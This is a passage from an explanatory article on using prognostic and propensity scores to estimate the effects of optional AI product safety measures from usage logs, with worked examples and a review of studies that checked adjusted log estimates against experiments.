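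This requires a stronger assumption. In the example of free and paid accounts, the plan completely determines uptake, so there can be no hidden confounding among users with the same record. The only doubtful assumption is that the plan is irrelevant to losses. The company cannot check this with current data because every free user has the setting, but it could check whether the two groups had similar losses before the change.

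The analyst can also match users on both kinds of score at once. *Doubly robust matching estimators for high dimensional confounding adjustment* (2016) proves that this identifies the effect if either the propensity score or the pair of prognostic scores is correct. Like all the results so far, this one assumes that X includes everything needed to remove confounding.

### What the score cannot add

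A prognostic score is sufficient in the statistical sense that it keeps all the information in X about Y(0). This does not guarantee that adjusting for the score removes confounding. Hansen claims that conclusions based on the score are "as valid as" conclusions based on all the recorded variables, so if adjusting for those variables leaves some confounding, adjusting for the score does too.

In Case 2, an extreme example, a score of 0.14 for every user meets Hansen's definition, but adjusting for it leaves the raw gap unchanged, as adjusting for the propensity score did.

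Newer theory still assumes that X removes confounding. In *Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Causal Inference with Continuous Treatments*, Choi, Tang and Li (2026) extend prognostic scores to treatments that come in amounts, which for parental controls might be the number of quiet hours per night. They call any summary of X that removes confounding a "sufficient confounder", and their proof that a prognostic score is one relies on this assumption about X.

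The assumption can hold even when the logs don't record why people turn a measure on. Those reasons don't bias the comparison if they add no information about Y(0) beyond what X contains. If they do add information, the comparison is biased unless several biases happen to cancel out.

Economists have often doubted that this condition can hold when people choose. Guido Imbens explains why in a 2010 commentary quoted on the blog The Incidental Economist: if two people were the same in every relevant respect, "why would they make different choices?" The blog's author applies this to studies that compare people on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme, with uninsured people. Whatever led similar people to choose differently, such as an unrecorded illness, could easily affect their health too.

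We can conclude from the argument that adopters and non-adopters with the same record probably differ in some way, but not that the difference affects the outcome. Analysts have to judge whether it does separately for each measure.

### Case 1 with a hidden taste for settings

Suppose the hidden influence on uptake in case 1 is a taste for exploring settings instead of caution. Half the users in each workload group have this taste, and the logs do not record it. These explorers are much more likely than others to come across the confirmation setting and turn it on.

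| Workload | Explorer | Users | Uptake | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Yes | 2,500 | 35% | 875 | 1,625 |
| Risky | No | 2,500 | 5% | 125 | 2,375 |
| Safe | Yes | 2,500 | 95% | 2,375 | 125 |
| Safe | No | 2,500 | 65% | 1,625 | 875 |

The hidden selection is strong. Among users with risky workloads, explorers make up 87.5% of adopters but 41% of non-adopters. But explorers lose data exactly as often as other users with the same workload and setting.

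The analyst, who cannot see the taste, calculates the prognostic score from the non-adopters and again gets 0.20 and 0.08. Adopters with these scores have loss rates of 0.16 and 0.04. The difference is −0.04 at both levels, so the estimated effect is −0.040 both on average and among adopters. This is correct even though the analyst never learns who the explorers are.

Now suppose that explorers also tend to find and switch on automatic backups, which lowers their risk by four percentage points compared with other users. To keep the average risk for each workload unchanged, let explorers have a risk two points below the old figure and everyone else a risk two points above it. The setting still lowers each user's risk by four points. The logs would now contain these results:

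| Workload | Setting | Users | Users who lose data | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | On | 1,000 | 145 | 14.5% |
| Risky | Off | 4,000 | 815 | 20.4% |
| Safe | On | 4,000 | 145 | 3.6% |
| Safe | Off | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |

The difference is 5.9 points for both workloads, so the analyst's estimate is −0.059, which overstates the benefit by nearly half. The bias is again the trait's effect multiplied by the difference in shares, −0.04 × 0.47 = −0.019. It is smaller than the bias in the raw gap, which is now −0.124, but the analyst cannot detect it, because the table would look the same if there were no hidden confounding and the setting lowered everyone's risk by 5.9 points.

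According to Cerqua's analysis, when an analyst compares adopters with non-adopters who have similar scores, the error in the estimated effect on adopters is the sum of two parts. The first is any remaining difference in scores between the groups, which is zero here because the analyst matches the scores exactly. The second is the difference between the groups' forecast errors. A group's forecast error is how far its average outcome without the measure would be from the forecast.

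The new scores, 0.204 and 0.095, are exactly right on average for the non-adopters who supplied the data. But without the setting, adopters would have had loss rates of 18.5% and 7.6%, so the scores are 1.9 percentage points too high for them in each workload group. Cerqua stresses that neither accurate predictions nor well-matched scores guarantee a correct estimate, and in this example the analyst has both, as far as anyone can check from the logs.

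### Scores that include the hidden trait

A natural response is to put the hidden trait into the score. Analysts can always describe hidden confounding by imagining an unrecorded variable U that, together with X, would remove all of it. *Sensitivity to Exogeneity Assumptions in Program Evaluation* uses this device to calculate how much an estimate could change. Wu and Fukumizu use it to extend Hansen's definition. They define a pair of scores, one for each potential outcome, such that

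Y(t) ⊥ (U, X) | sₜ(U, X), for t = 0 and t = 1.

If the analyst knew these scores, hidden confounding would no longer be a problem. In the last version of case 1, the score for Y(0) would be 0.22 for risky workloads and 0.10 for safe ones, or 0.18 and 0.06 if the user is an explorer. Adopters and non-adopters with the same score would differ by exactly four points. The analyst would not need to know U, since people with different traits but the same risk can share a score.

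But the logs do not contain these scores. To use them, the analyst has to know how the outcome depends on the score and how the scores are distributed among users with each record. Wu and Fukumizu note that both generally require information about U.

Wu and Fukumizu's method, Intact-VAE, is a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that learns to represent each record with a few unobserved numbers. They train it to predict each person's outcome from those numbers and the treatment, hoping that the numbers will act as a prognostic score. The network can then predict the same person's outcome under the other treatment.

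Such a method is trustworthy only if the effect is identified, meaning that only one value of the effect is compatible with the distribution of the recorded data. Wu and Fukumizu prove identification only when U is part of X, so that no confounding is hidden. Their proof also assumes that the expected outcomes with and without treatment both depend on the same summary of X, and that each value of the summary gives a different expected outcome. People with the same risk without the treatment must therefore have the same risk with it, which is not true in the example of deletion and transfer jobs.

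On hidden confounding, they offer "preliminary thoughts", including a conjecture that the network treats the hidden trait as uncertainty about the score. An earlier preprint, *Intact-VAE* (2021), claimed identification under hidden confounding in certain settings, but it now carries a note that its theoretical formulation is flawed and that readers should avoid it. Wu and Fukumizu's published 2022 version again assumes no hidden confounding and deals with poor overlap instead.

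The evidence for the harder case comes from simulations. In one set, Wu and Fukumizu generated 100 random datasets of 1,500 people for each of several causal structures, including one in which X was only a noisy proxy for the hidden confounder. Intact-VAE was clearly more accurate than CEVAE, an earlier network designed for hidden confounding, and did about as well with a hidden confounder as CEVAE did without one. However, the simulated data suited Intact-VAE, because the hidden trait was a single number and the network also represented it with a single number.

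Another test used about 79,000 real users of the social network Pokec, with simulated treatments and outcomes. The true effect was 1, and the hidden confounder was the user's age, district or joining date. Comparing treated and untreated users without adjustment gave estimates between 4.0 and 4.5. Intact-VAE removed most of this bias, but its estimates of 1.7 to 2.1 still exaggerated the effect by at least two thirds. Wu and Fukumizu explain that a user's other attributes and position in the network nearly determine the hidden confounder. This makes the test closer to case 1, where the recorded data are enough, than to case 2.

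CEVAE has had similar problems. Researchers had usually left open whether such networks find the right effect even with unlimited data, so Rissanen and Marttinen (2021) used CEVAE as a case study in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation With Deep Latent Variable Models*. Wu and Fukumizu cite that paper's results as evidence that CEVAE often fails. An analyst with ordinary usage logs therefore shouldn't expect a neural network to make up for a missing confounder without a separate argument that the effect is identified.

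### Which safety measures fit case 1

The condition is easiest to defend when the company decides who gets a measure. The course text *Introduction to Causal Inference* explains that no confounding remains if treatment depends only on recorded variables. A safeguard that a company switches on by region, app version or an automated risk rating meets this requirement if the analyst has the same data the company's system used. The difficulty is then a lack of overlap. When OpenAI places users in the teen version of ChatGPT because its system estimates that they are under 18, the analyst may know the estimate, but few users with the same estimate will have the adult version. A prognostic score probably cannot solve this, because age itself is likely to affect the harms in question.

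Optional measures come closest to case 1 when people turn them on more or less by accident. Some users see an announcement or banner that others miss, and users who like to explore menus find settings that others never open. If these are the main reasons people turn a measure on, and the logs contain the main causes of harm, the remaining bias may be small.

The confirmation setting for a coding agent is a plausible candidate for this approach. An agent's logs can show which commands it runs, whether the project is under version control (which keeps old copies of files), how much experience the user has and whether the user has lost files before. The analyst could add a rating of the user's expertise, like the one Anthropic used. The logs mostly don't show how careful people are outside the agent, for example whether they back up to a separate drive. Careful people probably turn on the setting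 more often, so the estimate would still tend to overstate its protective effect somewhat.

Prognostic scores suit parental controls badly, because parents probably link accounts when they supervise closely or when their child is already having trouble, and both reasons arise mostly outside the product. Two teenagers with identical chat histories may differ in what their parents have noticed at home or heard from a school, and that difference may be why only one has a linked account. Close supervision and existing trouble bias the comparison in opposite directions, so the analyst cannot be sure whether the estimate is too high or too low.

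Measures that people adopt to control their own behaviour, such as a daily limit on chatbot use, have the same problem. Someone may set a limit on the day they realise they are losing control of their use. The logs from previous weeks will record long or late sessions, but not the realisation. Another user with the same history who sets no limit may be in less trouble, or may not have noticed the trouble yet.

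## Fitting and checking a prognostic score

In case 1 the analyst could read the prognostic score off a small table. Real logs contain hundreds of variables, so the analyst has to estimate the score with a statistical model, in this order:

1. Choose users without the measure on whom to fit the model.
2. Fit a model that predicts the harm from what the logs recorded before follow-up. For a yes-or-no harm this could be a logistic regression, which gives each user a probability.
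3. Apply the model to everyone in the comparison, including adopters, to get each user's predicted risk without the measure.
4. Match each adopter to one or more non-adopters with similar scores, or sort all users into bands of similar scores.
5. Check the matches or bands, ideally before looking at the outcomes, so that a welcome result can't influence which version the analyst keeps.
6. Compare harm between adopters and non-adopters within each pair or band, and average the differences over the adopters.

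This gives the effect on adopters.

### Fitting and comparing on the same non-adopters

Using all the non-adopters in step 1 can bias the result, because they also serve as the comparison group in step 6.

Suppose 100 adopters and 100 non-adopters all have a 10% risk of losing files, the setting has no effect, and nothing in the logs predicts losses. Ten people in each group lose files. The analyst fits a very flexible model to the non-adopters, and it partly memorises their outcomes. Its prediction for each non-adopter is halfway between the overall 10% rate and that user's outcome.

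| Group | Users | Predicted risk | Users who lose files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adopters who lost files | 10 | 55% | 10 |
| Non-adopters who did not | 90 | 5% | 0 |
| Adopters | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The analyst did not use the adopters' outcomes to fit the model, so every adopter gets a score of 10%. The non-adopters with the closest scores are at 5%, and none of them lost files. The analyst therefore compares a loss rate of 10% among adopters with a rate of zero among the matched non-adopters, and a setting that does nothing appears to harm one user in ten. If the analyst had fitted the model to other people, the non-adopters would also have scores of about 10%, whether or not they lost files, and the bias would disappear.

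Simpler models overfit less, but they still overfit. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2013) shows that, with ordinary regression, untreated people who happened to do better than their records suggested get predictions that are too good, and those who did worse get predictions that are too bad. For a safety measure, the low-risk band would then contain too many lucky non-adopters, so the measure would look worse than it is for low-risk users and, for the opposite reason, better than it is for high-risk users. These errors partly cancel in an overall average, but they can reverse a conclusion about who benefits.

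One example is a randomised trial of job training with 2,530 men. When the researchers fitted the predictions to the whole control group, the men with the lowest predicted earnings appeared to gain $2,380 over 30 months. When they kept each man's earnings from influencing his own prediction, that gain became small and statistically insignificant, and the men with the highest predicted earnings gained most, about $3,600. In simulations modelled on this trial, with no true effect, fitting to the whole control group gave estimates that were wrong by more than $1,000 for both the lowest and the highest third.

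The bias decreases with sample size and increases with the number of variables. Usage logs are large, but if only 50 non-adopters came to harm, a model with 200 variables can still overfit to those 50.

### Three groups on whom to fit the score

The analyst can fit the model to users' outcomes from before the launch. Nobody had the measure then, so every outcome is a Y(0), even for people who later adopted it. Some of these users may reappear in the comparison, but the model cannot memorise their later outcomes because it is fitted only to the earlier ones.

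A score fitted to an old version of the coding agent can bias the comparison if a new version changes risk by different amounts for users with the same score. If the new version halves everyone's risk, the old score still works, because users with equal scores still have equal risks and the comparison uses current outcomes. But suppose that users with large projects and users with unattended jobs both had a 20% risk of losing files under the old version, and that the new version cuts the risk to 10% for large projects only. Both kinds of user still have an old score of 0.20. If 80% of the adopters with that score have large projects, compared with 20% of the non-adopters, their loss rates without the setting would be 12% and 18%, so a setting that has no effect would appear to prevent a third of losses.

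An outdated prognostic score is less of a problem in a randomised trial, where randomisation has already removed confounding and the score only adds precision. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) reports practically no bias from scores trained on historical patients, even when the historical data were irrelevant to the trial. In a log study the score has to remove the confounding, so an outdated score can bias the estimate.

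**Setting aside some non-adopters.** Aikens, Greaves and Baiocchi (2019), in *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies*, propose fitting the score on a subset of the untreated people, called the pilot set, and then discarding that subset. They first match each treated person to two untreated people with similar records, because a random subset might contain few people who resemble the treated group. They put one of the two, picked at random, in the pilot set and keep the other available for the comparison. If the dataset is too large for this matching, they suggest selecting the pilot set at random, if necessary within groups defined by important variables.

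Fitting the score on a separate pilot set of non-adopters leaves fewer of them for the comparison. For a common harm, this loses little precision. Setting aside 10,000 of 100,000 non-adopters increases the standard error of their loss rate by only about 5%. Aikens and colleagues tested the design on 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 people, about 100 of them treated, with ten recorded variables of which at most two mattered. They set aside about 100 untreated people as the pilot set and matched treated people to the remaining untreated people on both the prognostic and the propensity score. With one match per treated person, the mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, was 12–36% lower than with propensity matching on the full data. But the simulation had about 19 untreated people for every treated one. An analyst has fewer non-adopters to spare if most users have adopted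 the measure.

The analyst can use data from all non-adopters without using anyone's own outcome to score them, by dividing them into ten parts and scoring each part with a model fitted on the other nine. *Finding and assessing treatment effect sweet spots in clinical trial data* (2020) used this technique, called prevalidation, for 2,743 untreated patients, then fitted a final model on all of them to score the treated patients. Prevalidation uses all the data, although the scores come from slightly different models.

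The technique can fail when the analyst leaves out only one person at a time. In the example above, leaving out a user who lost files gives a predicted risk of 9 in 99, or 9.1%, and leaving out one who did not gives 10 in 99, or 10.1%. The adopters' predicted risk of 10% is closer to 10.1%, so the analyst would again match them only to people without losses. Abadie and colleagues found similar erratic results when the predictors took only a few values. Their most accurate method split the untreated people at random into a fitting half and a comparison half, estimated the effect, and averaged the results of 100 such splits. A single split had little bias, but in the job-training simulations its estimates varied so much that its total error exceeded that of the biased method.

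Pre-launch users are probably the best choice for fitting the score when neither the model nor its users have changed much. Otherwise, a pilot set is suitable if the harm is common and there are many non-adopters, and repeated splitting is suitable if the dataset is smaller.

### What the analyst can check

An analyst can check propensity score matching by comparing the recorded variables of the two matched groups. This check reveals little about a prognostic score, which allows those variables to differ. In *Doubly robust matching estimators for high dimensional confounding adjustment*, Antonelli and colleagues compared men and women in 205,934 surgery records. Matching on the prognostic score left the two groups' recorded characteristics about as different as before. The score is supposed to balance Y(0), but the analyst can't check this directly because the logs never contain Y(0) for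 adopters.

The analyst can test the score on non-adopters whose outcomes were not used to fit it. If 1,000 of them have a score of 0.20, about 200 should come to harm. The test is worth repeating on non-adopters with high propensity scores, because their records most resemble those of adopters. With pre-launch data, the analyst can also test the score on people who later adopted the measure, though only on those who were already users before launch and stayed long enough to adopt it.

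When the analyst fits the score on non-adopters, the adopters' scores are, in the words of *Assignment-Control Plots*, "necessarily extrapolations". This matters little if both groups have similar records. But suppose nearly all non-adopters work on projects with fewer than 1,000 files, while many adopters have projects with 50,000. The model then extends a pattern from small projects to large ones, with no large-project non-adopters to check it against.

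The plots in that paper help find such problems by showing each user as a point, with the propensity score on the horizontal axis and the prognostic score on the vertical axis. Adopters with no non-adopters nearby have no good match. The plot also shows which way confounding by recorded variables biases the raw gap. If the users at highest risk are the least likely to adopt, as in case 1, the raw gap exaggerates the benefit.

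### Matching on both scores

Because the analyst can't fully verify the prognostic score, it helps to match on the propensity score too, as a safeguard. The analyst matches each adopter to the non-adopter whose two scores are closest, after adjusting for how much each score varies and how closely the two are correlated.

The prognostic and propensity models each tend to leave out variables that the other includes. When there are many variables, analysts often use the lasso, a form of regression that drops variables with little predictive value. A lasso model of harm may drop a variable that predicts harm weakly but uptake strongly, while the propensity model will probably keep it. Leaving that variable out could bias the comparison.

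*On the joint use of propensity and prognostic scores in estimation* (Leacy and Stuart, 2014) compared joint and single-score methods in simulations where one, both or neither of the models had the wrong form. The two joint methods that used full matching, which places every person in a matched set and lets the sets vary in size, performed well throughout. Joint methods were at least as robust as single-score methods even when both models were wrong. *Practical recommendations on double score matching for estimating causal effects* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that prognostic matching alone did best in those simulations when its model was correct, but that joint matching was close behind and more robust to errors in the model.

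Antonelli and colleagues simulated a harder case, with 200 people, 1,000 recorded variables and a true effect of 1. They ran each simulation 1,000 times. Both models had the right form in the linear version but not in the nonlinear one.

| Matching on | Bias, linear | Mean squared error, linear | Bias, nonlinear | Mean squared error, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity score | 0.255 | 0.282 | 0.368 | 0.317 |
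| Prognostic score | 0.242 | 0.116 | 0.253 | 0.140 |
| Both | 0.085 | 0.061 | 0.067 | 0.133 |

Joint matching had by far the smallest bias in both versions. But in the nonlinear version its estimates varied more from run to run, so its total error was only slightly smaller than that of prognostic matching. The double robustness theorem requires at least one correct model, so it cannot explain the small bias in that version, and other nonlinear patterns might give worse results. The proof also assumes that the analyst fits the scores on separate people, so joint matching still requires a carefully chosen fitting sample.

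Zhang and colleagues recommend first using a lasso to find the variables that predict the outcome, then fitting the propensity score on those variables only and the prognostic score on all variables. This keeps variables that affect only uptake out of the propensity score, where they would reduce precision. The analyst then checks overlap and matches with replacement, so one non-adopter can be matched to several adopters. Zhang and colleagues warn that their simulations covered only continuous, normally distributed variables and outcomes, so the advice may not carry over to a rare yes-or-no harm.

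Joint matching also made results harder to overturn in the simulations by Aikens and colleagues. A hidden trait would have had to multiply some people's odds of treatment by about 2.5 to overturn a typical result from propensity matching, and by about 5 to overturn one from joint matching. But when the researchers added a hidden confounder to the simulation, every method gave biased estimates.

### One summary for uptake and outcome

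Instead of fitting two scores, an analyst can look for a single summary that does both jobs. Choi and colleagues prove a result that makes this easier. Written for a setting that is on or off, a summary z(X) has the required property if

(Y, A) ⊥ X | z(X).

In other words, among users with the same summary z(X), the rest of the record gives no information about the recorded outcome and uptake taken together. They show that this holds exactly when z(X) keeps all the information in the record about uptake and all the information about each potential outcome.

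Hansen's definition involves Y(0), which the logs lack for adopters, while this condition involves only recorded quantities. If there is no hidden confounding, adopters and non-adopters with the same record would have equal risk if neither group used the measure, and equal risk if both did. A summary that predicts recorded outcomes in both groups therefore also predicts both potential outcomes.

In the earlier example of deletion and transfer jobs, all users had a prognostic score of 0.20, although the setting helped only those with deletion jobs. A summary that meets the new condition must separate the two types of job, because their loss rates differ among adopters. It can therefore give both the average effect and the effect on adopters.

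The drawback is that the summary must also keep variables that affect only uptake. In the example of free and paid accounts, it would have to include the plan, so overlap would fail again. Choi and colleagues developed their estimation method for treatments that vary in amount, so an analyst of an on/off setting can use the theorem more readily than the software.

### Using the score to check other methods

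A prognostic score is also useful to an analyst who matches or weights on the propensity score alone. Matching rarely balances every variable, but some of the remaining differences do not bias the estimate. For example, the estimate will be biased if adopters run fewer unattended jobs than their matches, but not if they use dark mode more often. The prognostic score weights each difference by how strongly the variable predicts harm.

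This works because, as Aikens and colleagues show, the bias equals the average difference in true prognostic scores within the pairs when each treated person has one match and there is no hidden confounding. If adopters have an average true score of 0.11 and their matches average 0.14, the estimate will overstate the benefit by three percentage points.

Stuart, Lee and Leacy (2013), in *Prognostic score-based balance measures can be a useful diagnostic*, tested the idea on simulated data. They adjusted for confounding with three propensity-score methods, calculated several measures of the remaining imbalance, and correlated each measure with the actual bias. The average difference across individual variables correlated well with the bias, but the difference in prognostic scores had the highest correlation overall, and errors in the prognostic model generally had little effect on that correlation.

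An analyst who has matched on a prognostic score cannot use the same score to check for balance, because the matching has already balanced it. A score fitted on different users or with a different kind of model would be more informative, but it still couldn't detect an imbalance in something the logs don't record.

### Rare harms

The number of harmed users limits how much a model can learn. *Assignment-Control Plots* includes a study of deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery, which occur in fewer than 5% of cases. Its pilot set of 14,726 operations would contain at most about 740 deaths, yet the paper describes fitting the score as difficult. A pilot set of that size would contain one or two cases of a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

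When few users come to harm, a flexible model overfits, while a heavily regularised one gives nearly everybody the same score. Matching on a score that hardly varies removes little confounding, so the estimate stays close to the raw difference between adopters and non-adopters. Setting users aside to fit the score also makes the estimate noticeably less precise. If 60 non-adopters came to harm, the standard error of their harm rate is about 13% of the rate. Putting half of those cases in the pilot set raises it to about 18%.

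When harm is rare, the analyst can pool several years of pre-launch data, at the risk of more drift, or use a few predictors that earlier research has linked to the harm. Matching on both the propensity score and the prognostic score is especially useful in this case. Uptake is usually common even when harm is rare, so the logs may have enough data to fit a good propensity score but only a poor prognostic one.

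An analyst studying permanent data loss might instead fit the score to a more frequent event, such as deletions that users later undo. This works only if users with the same risk of an undone deletion also have the same risk of permanent loss. Suppose that users with and without version control both have a 10% chance of undoing a deletion, but their risks of permanent loss are 0.1% and 1%, respectively. If 80% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters have version control, their rates of permanent loss without the setting would be 0.28% and 0.82%. Adjusting for the score would not remove this difference, because everyone has the same score, so a setting with no effect would appear to prevent about two thirds of permanent losses.

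Using undone deletions as the outcome is riskier still, because a confirmation prompt might stop many trivial mistakes but few serious ones. The analyst can more safely use them as a predictor, by adding each user's count of undone deletions from before uptake to the recorded variables. Fitting the model to permanent losses then estimates how much that count matters.

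## How closely adjusted log data have matched experiments

Researchers can test an adjustment method when they have an experiment and also records of people who got the same treatment without random assignment. They apply the method to the records and compare the resulting estimate with the experimental one. If the experiment and the records cover similar people and define the outcome in the same way, any gap too large to be chance is mostly confounding that the adjustment failed to remove. In some tests the two estimates nearly agree, while in others the adjusted estimate is several times too large.

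### Link sharing on Facebook

In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) studied whether seeing a friend share a web link leads people to share it too. Friends often have similar interests, so they may share the same link without influencing each other. In an experiment with 220 million observations, Facebook randomly chose pairs of users and links and hid friends' posts of that link from that user. Seeing a friend's post made users 6.8 times as likely to share the link, raising the rate from 0.019% when Facebook hid the post to 0.130%.

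Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experimental control group with 677 million observations of users who had not seen a friend share the link. They adjusted for differences with propensity scores and varied the information used to calculate them.

| Information in the score | Estimated increase in sharing | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw comparison) | 28.5 times | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22 times | 231% |
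| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20 times | 195% |
| The same, plus past shares from the same website | 8.8 times | 29% |
| The same, plus past shares from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 times | Under 10% |

Most of the improvement came from one variable, the number of links from the same website that the user had shared in the previous six months. Including it in the score removed 91% of the bias. Including the full set of more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%, and the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. When Eckles and Bakshy left out past shares from the same website but kept those from all the others, they got an estimate of 11.6 times, so shares from other websites only partly made up for the missing variable.

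The adjustment worked much less well for websites that had been unpopular before the study. Hardly anyone had shared links from them, so the key variable was zero for nearly every user. For the least popular fifth of websites, the estimates remained badly biased whichever variables Eckles and Bakshy included in the propensity score.

### Advertising on Facebook

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, ran a similar test on 663 advertising experiments and got much worse results. In each experiment, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group, who could see the ads, and a control group, who could not. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw at least one ad. To imitate a company that had not run an experiment, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who had seen an ad with those who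 had not.

They expressed the results as lift, the percentage by which ads raise the rate of some action among the people who see them. If 1.2% of those people buy a product and 1.0% would have bought it anyway, the lift is 20%.

The researchers had over 5,000 variables for each user and tried two methods. For propensity matching, they sorted users into 100 bands by propensity score and compared users who had seen an ad with those who had not within each band. They then averaged the differences, weighting each band by the number of users in it who had seen an ad. Double machine learning uses one model to predict the outcome and another to predict who sees an ad, and combines them so that small errors in either have little effect on the estimate. Each model makes predictions only for users whose data were not used to fit it.

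| Outcome | Median lift, experiment | Median lift, double machine learning | Median lift, propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The experiments measured 1,673 outcomes, and for three quarters of them the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental result. The estimate was usually closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison was, but in roughly a fifth of cases the method did not reduce the error or made it worse.

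### Why the Facebook results differ

The size of the effects explains part of the difference. Both studies had to estimate how often the treated people would have acted without the treatment. Suppose 1,050 people buy a product after seeing an ad with a true lift of 5%, so 1,000 would have bought it anyway. An estimated lift of 24% implies that only about 847 would have, which is 15% too low. When Eckles and Bakshy added only past shares from the same website to the basic variables, their estimate of sharing without exposure was 22% too low. This larger error distorted the estimated effect less because the true effect was so large.

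The same applies to safety measures. In case 1 of the invented example, the confirmation setting lowered adopters' loss rate from 10.4% to 6.4%. If the adjusted comparison overestimated the loss rate without the setting by 15%, at 12.0%, the analyst would report a reduction of 5.6 percentage points instead of 4.0. If the setting prevented only one loss in twenty, the same error would make its effect look four times as large as it is. Adjusted logs can therefore be accurate enough to show that a measure works very well, but not to show whether a weak measure works at all.

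Effect size doesn't fully explain the differences in error, since the same calculation for page views gives an error of about 30%. The studies also differed in how well the recorded data captured the reasons for exposure. People see a friend's post about a link largely because they and their friends have similar tastes, and past sharing measures those tastes well.

Gordon and colleagues also had up to a month of each user's earlier purchases or page views. But whether someone sees an ad also depends on how often they visit Facebook during the campaign, which other advertisers are bidding, and the system's latest prediction of how they will respond. Gordon and colleagues had the prediction from the first time the system considered showing the user the ad, but not the later updates. Advertising platforms usually don't keep the details of each auction, partly because storage would be expensive.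 Gordon and colleagues therefore consider the failure "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'".

They cite Tunuguntla (2021) as an encouraging exception. Tunuguntla built a bidding system that recorded every ad request, then used its records to recover an experimental result accurately.

Companies that use an algorithm to promote a safety setting could similarly log which users were eligible to see a banner, which ones saw it and how likely the algorithm was to show it to each. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) notes that companies do not always record such probabilities for content that an algorithm could have shown but didn't. These records would show why a user heard about the setting, but not why some users who saw the banner turned the setting on while others closed the banner.

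### Job training

Research on job training has a longer history of studying choices that people make for themselves. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, compared estimates from US tax records with the results of 37 randomised trials of training and employment programmes. They trained a model on people who did not take part and used it to predict what each participant would have earned without the programme. They combined this model with a propensity model using double machine learning.

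The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93. The typical error in the estimates from tax records was $2,073 in annual earnings, slightly less than the $2,126 typical of the trials, which are unbiased but much smaller. The earnings model did about as well without the propensity model. This supports using prognostic scores, because predicted earnings without the programme are a prognostic score.

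Methods from the 1980s and 1990s performed far worse on the same trials, with error from bias alone of about $4,000 or more, compared with $1,717 for the new method. Chetty and colleagues attribute the improvement to combining longer work histories with models flexible enough to use them, since neither helped much alone.

Chetty and colleagues do not claim to have removed all confounding, since tax records don't measure motivation, for example. They use the 37 trials to measure how large the remaining bias tends to be, and allow for a similar bias when they evaluate a programme that has no trial. A company that had run experiments on many of its safety settings could do the same for the rest. But they warn that this is credible only for programmes similar to those in the trials, so the job-training figures can't be used to estimate the likely bias for a chatbot's parental controls. Chetty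 also leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.

Cerqua tested prognostic matching on a much smaller scale, with 185 men from a 1970s job training experiment and 15,992 people from a national survey. In the experiment, training raised annual earnings by an estimated $1,794. Matching on a prognostic score gave an estimate of $1,651, and matching on a propensity score gave $1,991. The experimental estimate alone has a standard error of $670, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

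Cerqua also fitted prognostic scores using only data from before the programme, much as an analyst might fit a score on users from before a safety measure's launch. With those scores, the estimated gain was only $1,135 using matching and $685 using weighting. One likely reason is that the model was fitted to predict earnings one year ahead, while the outcome was measured three years after the last available data. An analyst who uses pre-launch logs can avoid this mismatch by fitting the score to outcomes over the same follow-up period as the comparison, such as 30 days.

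### A Windows feature that users could turn on

The closest parallel to an optional safety setting is a Windows feature that Young and Dillon (2026) studied in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*. Microsoft has not disclosed what the feature does, but users could turn it on in their settings. In December 2022, Microsoft turned it on for two weeks on a random selection of devices whose owners had not done so. Young and Dillon compared this experiment with a separate sample in which 4.5% of devices had the feature on by choice.

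How well the adjusted estimates matched the experiment depended on the outcome measured. For a general measure of device performance, Young and Dillon first excluded the 32% of devices with the most extreme propensity scores, nearly all of which were very unlikely to have the feature on. All five of their adjustment methods then gave results consistent with the experiment. However, the estimates depended heavily on the choice of prediction model, and with the worst models they were no better than the raw comparison.

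Every method failed to match the experiment on the outcome that the feature was designed to change. In the experiment, the feature reduced the probability of this outcome by 43%, but the best adjusted estimate was a 54% reduction, hardly different from the raw comparison. The recorded variables explained about 13% of the variation in general performance and almost none in the targeted outcome. The data did not include earlier values of either outcome.

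Young and Dillon suspect a hidden confounder. They also ran a common check to see whether a hidden trait as influential as the strongest recorded one could account for the entire effect. Such a trait could not, so the estimate passed, even though it was too large by a quarter. The check correctly indicated that the feature had an effect, but it did not show how large the error was.

The study's design may have contributed to the error. Like the hormone therapy study, it compared non-users with existing users, who had turned the feature on earlier and kept it on. It is unclear from the data how much of the gap would have closed if the study had compared only new adopters with non-users.

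### What this means for AI safety measures

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used prognostic scores or proxies to estimate the effect of an AI safety measure that users choose whether to use. The nearest work on AI products addresses other questions, such as how model quality affects engagement in Tribbia's simulation.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) considers users who choose between language models and then rate the answers. A hidden preference, such as a taste for concise prose, can affect both the choice and the rating. The paper therefore combines a small experiment that assigns models at random with a replay of stored prompts through every model. It proves that these two sources are enough to work out how users would rate each model on average. The logs then only make the estimate more precise.

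Replay is less useful for many safety measures. The effect of a confirmation prompt depends on how the user responds to it, which a replay cannot reproduce. An analyst could rerun an automatic filter on stored conversations to see what it would have blocked, but not how the user would have continued. The proof by Jin and Syrgkanis covers only single answers, not conversations in which each message depends on the last.

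Adjustment worked best when the data included a long record of the behaviour being measured. Tax records show everyone's earnings every year, and many Facebook users had often shared links from the same popular websites. Serious harms from AI products are much rarer. If one user in 1,000 suffers a harm each month, after six months about six in 1,000 will have one on their record. The other 994 will all have the same record of no harm, although their risks may differ widely.

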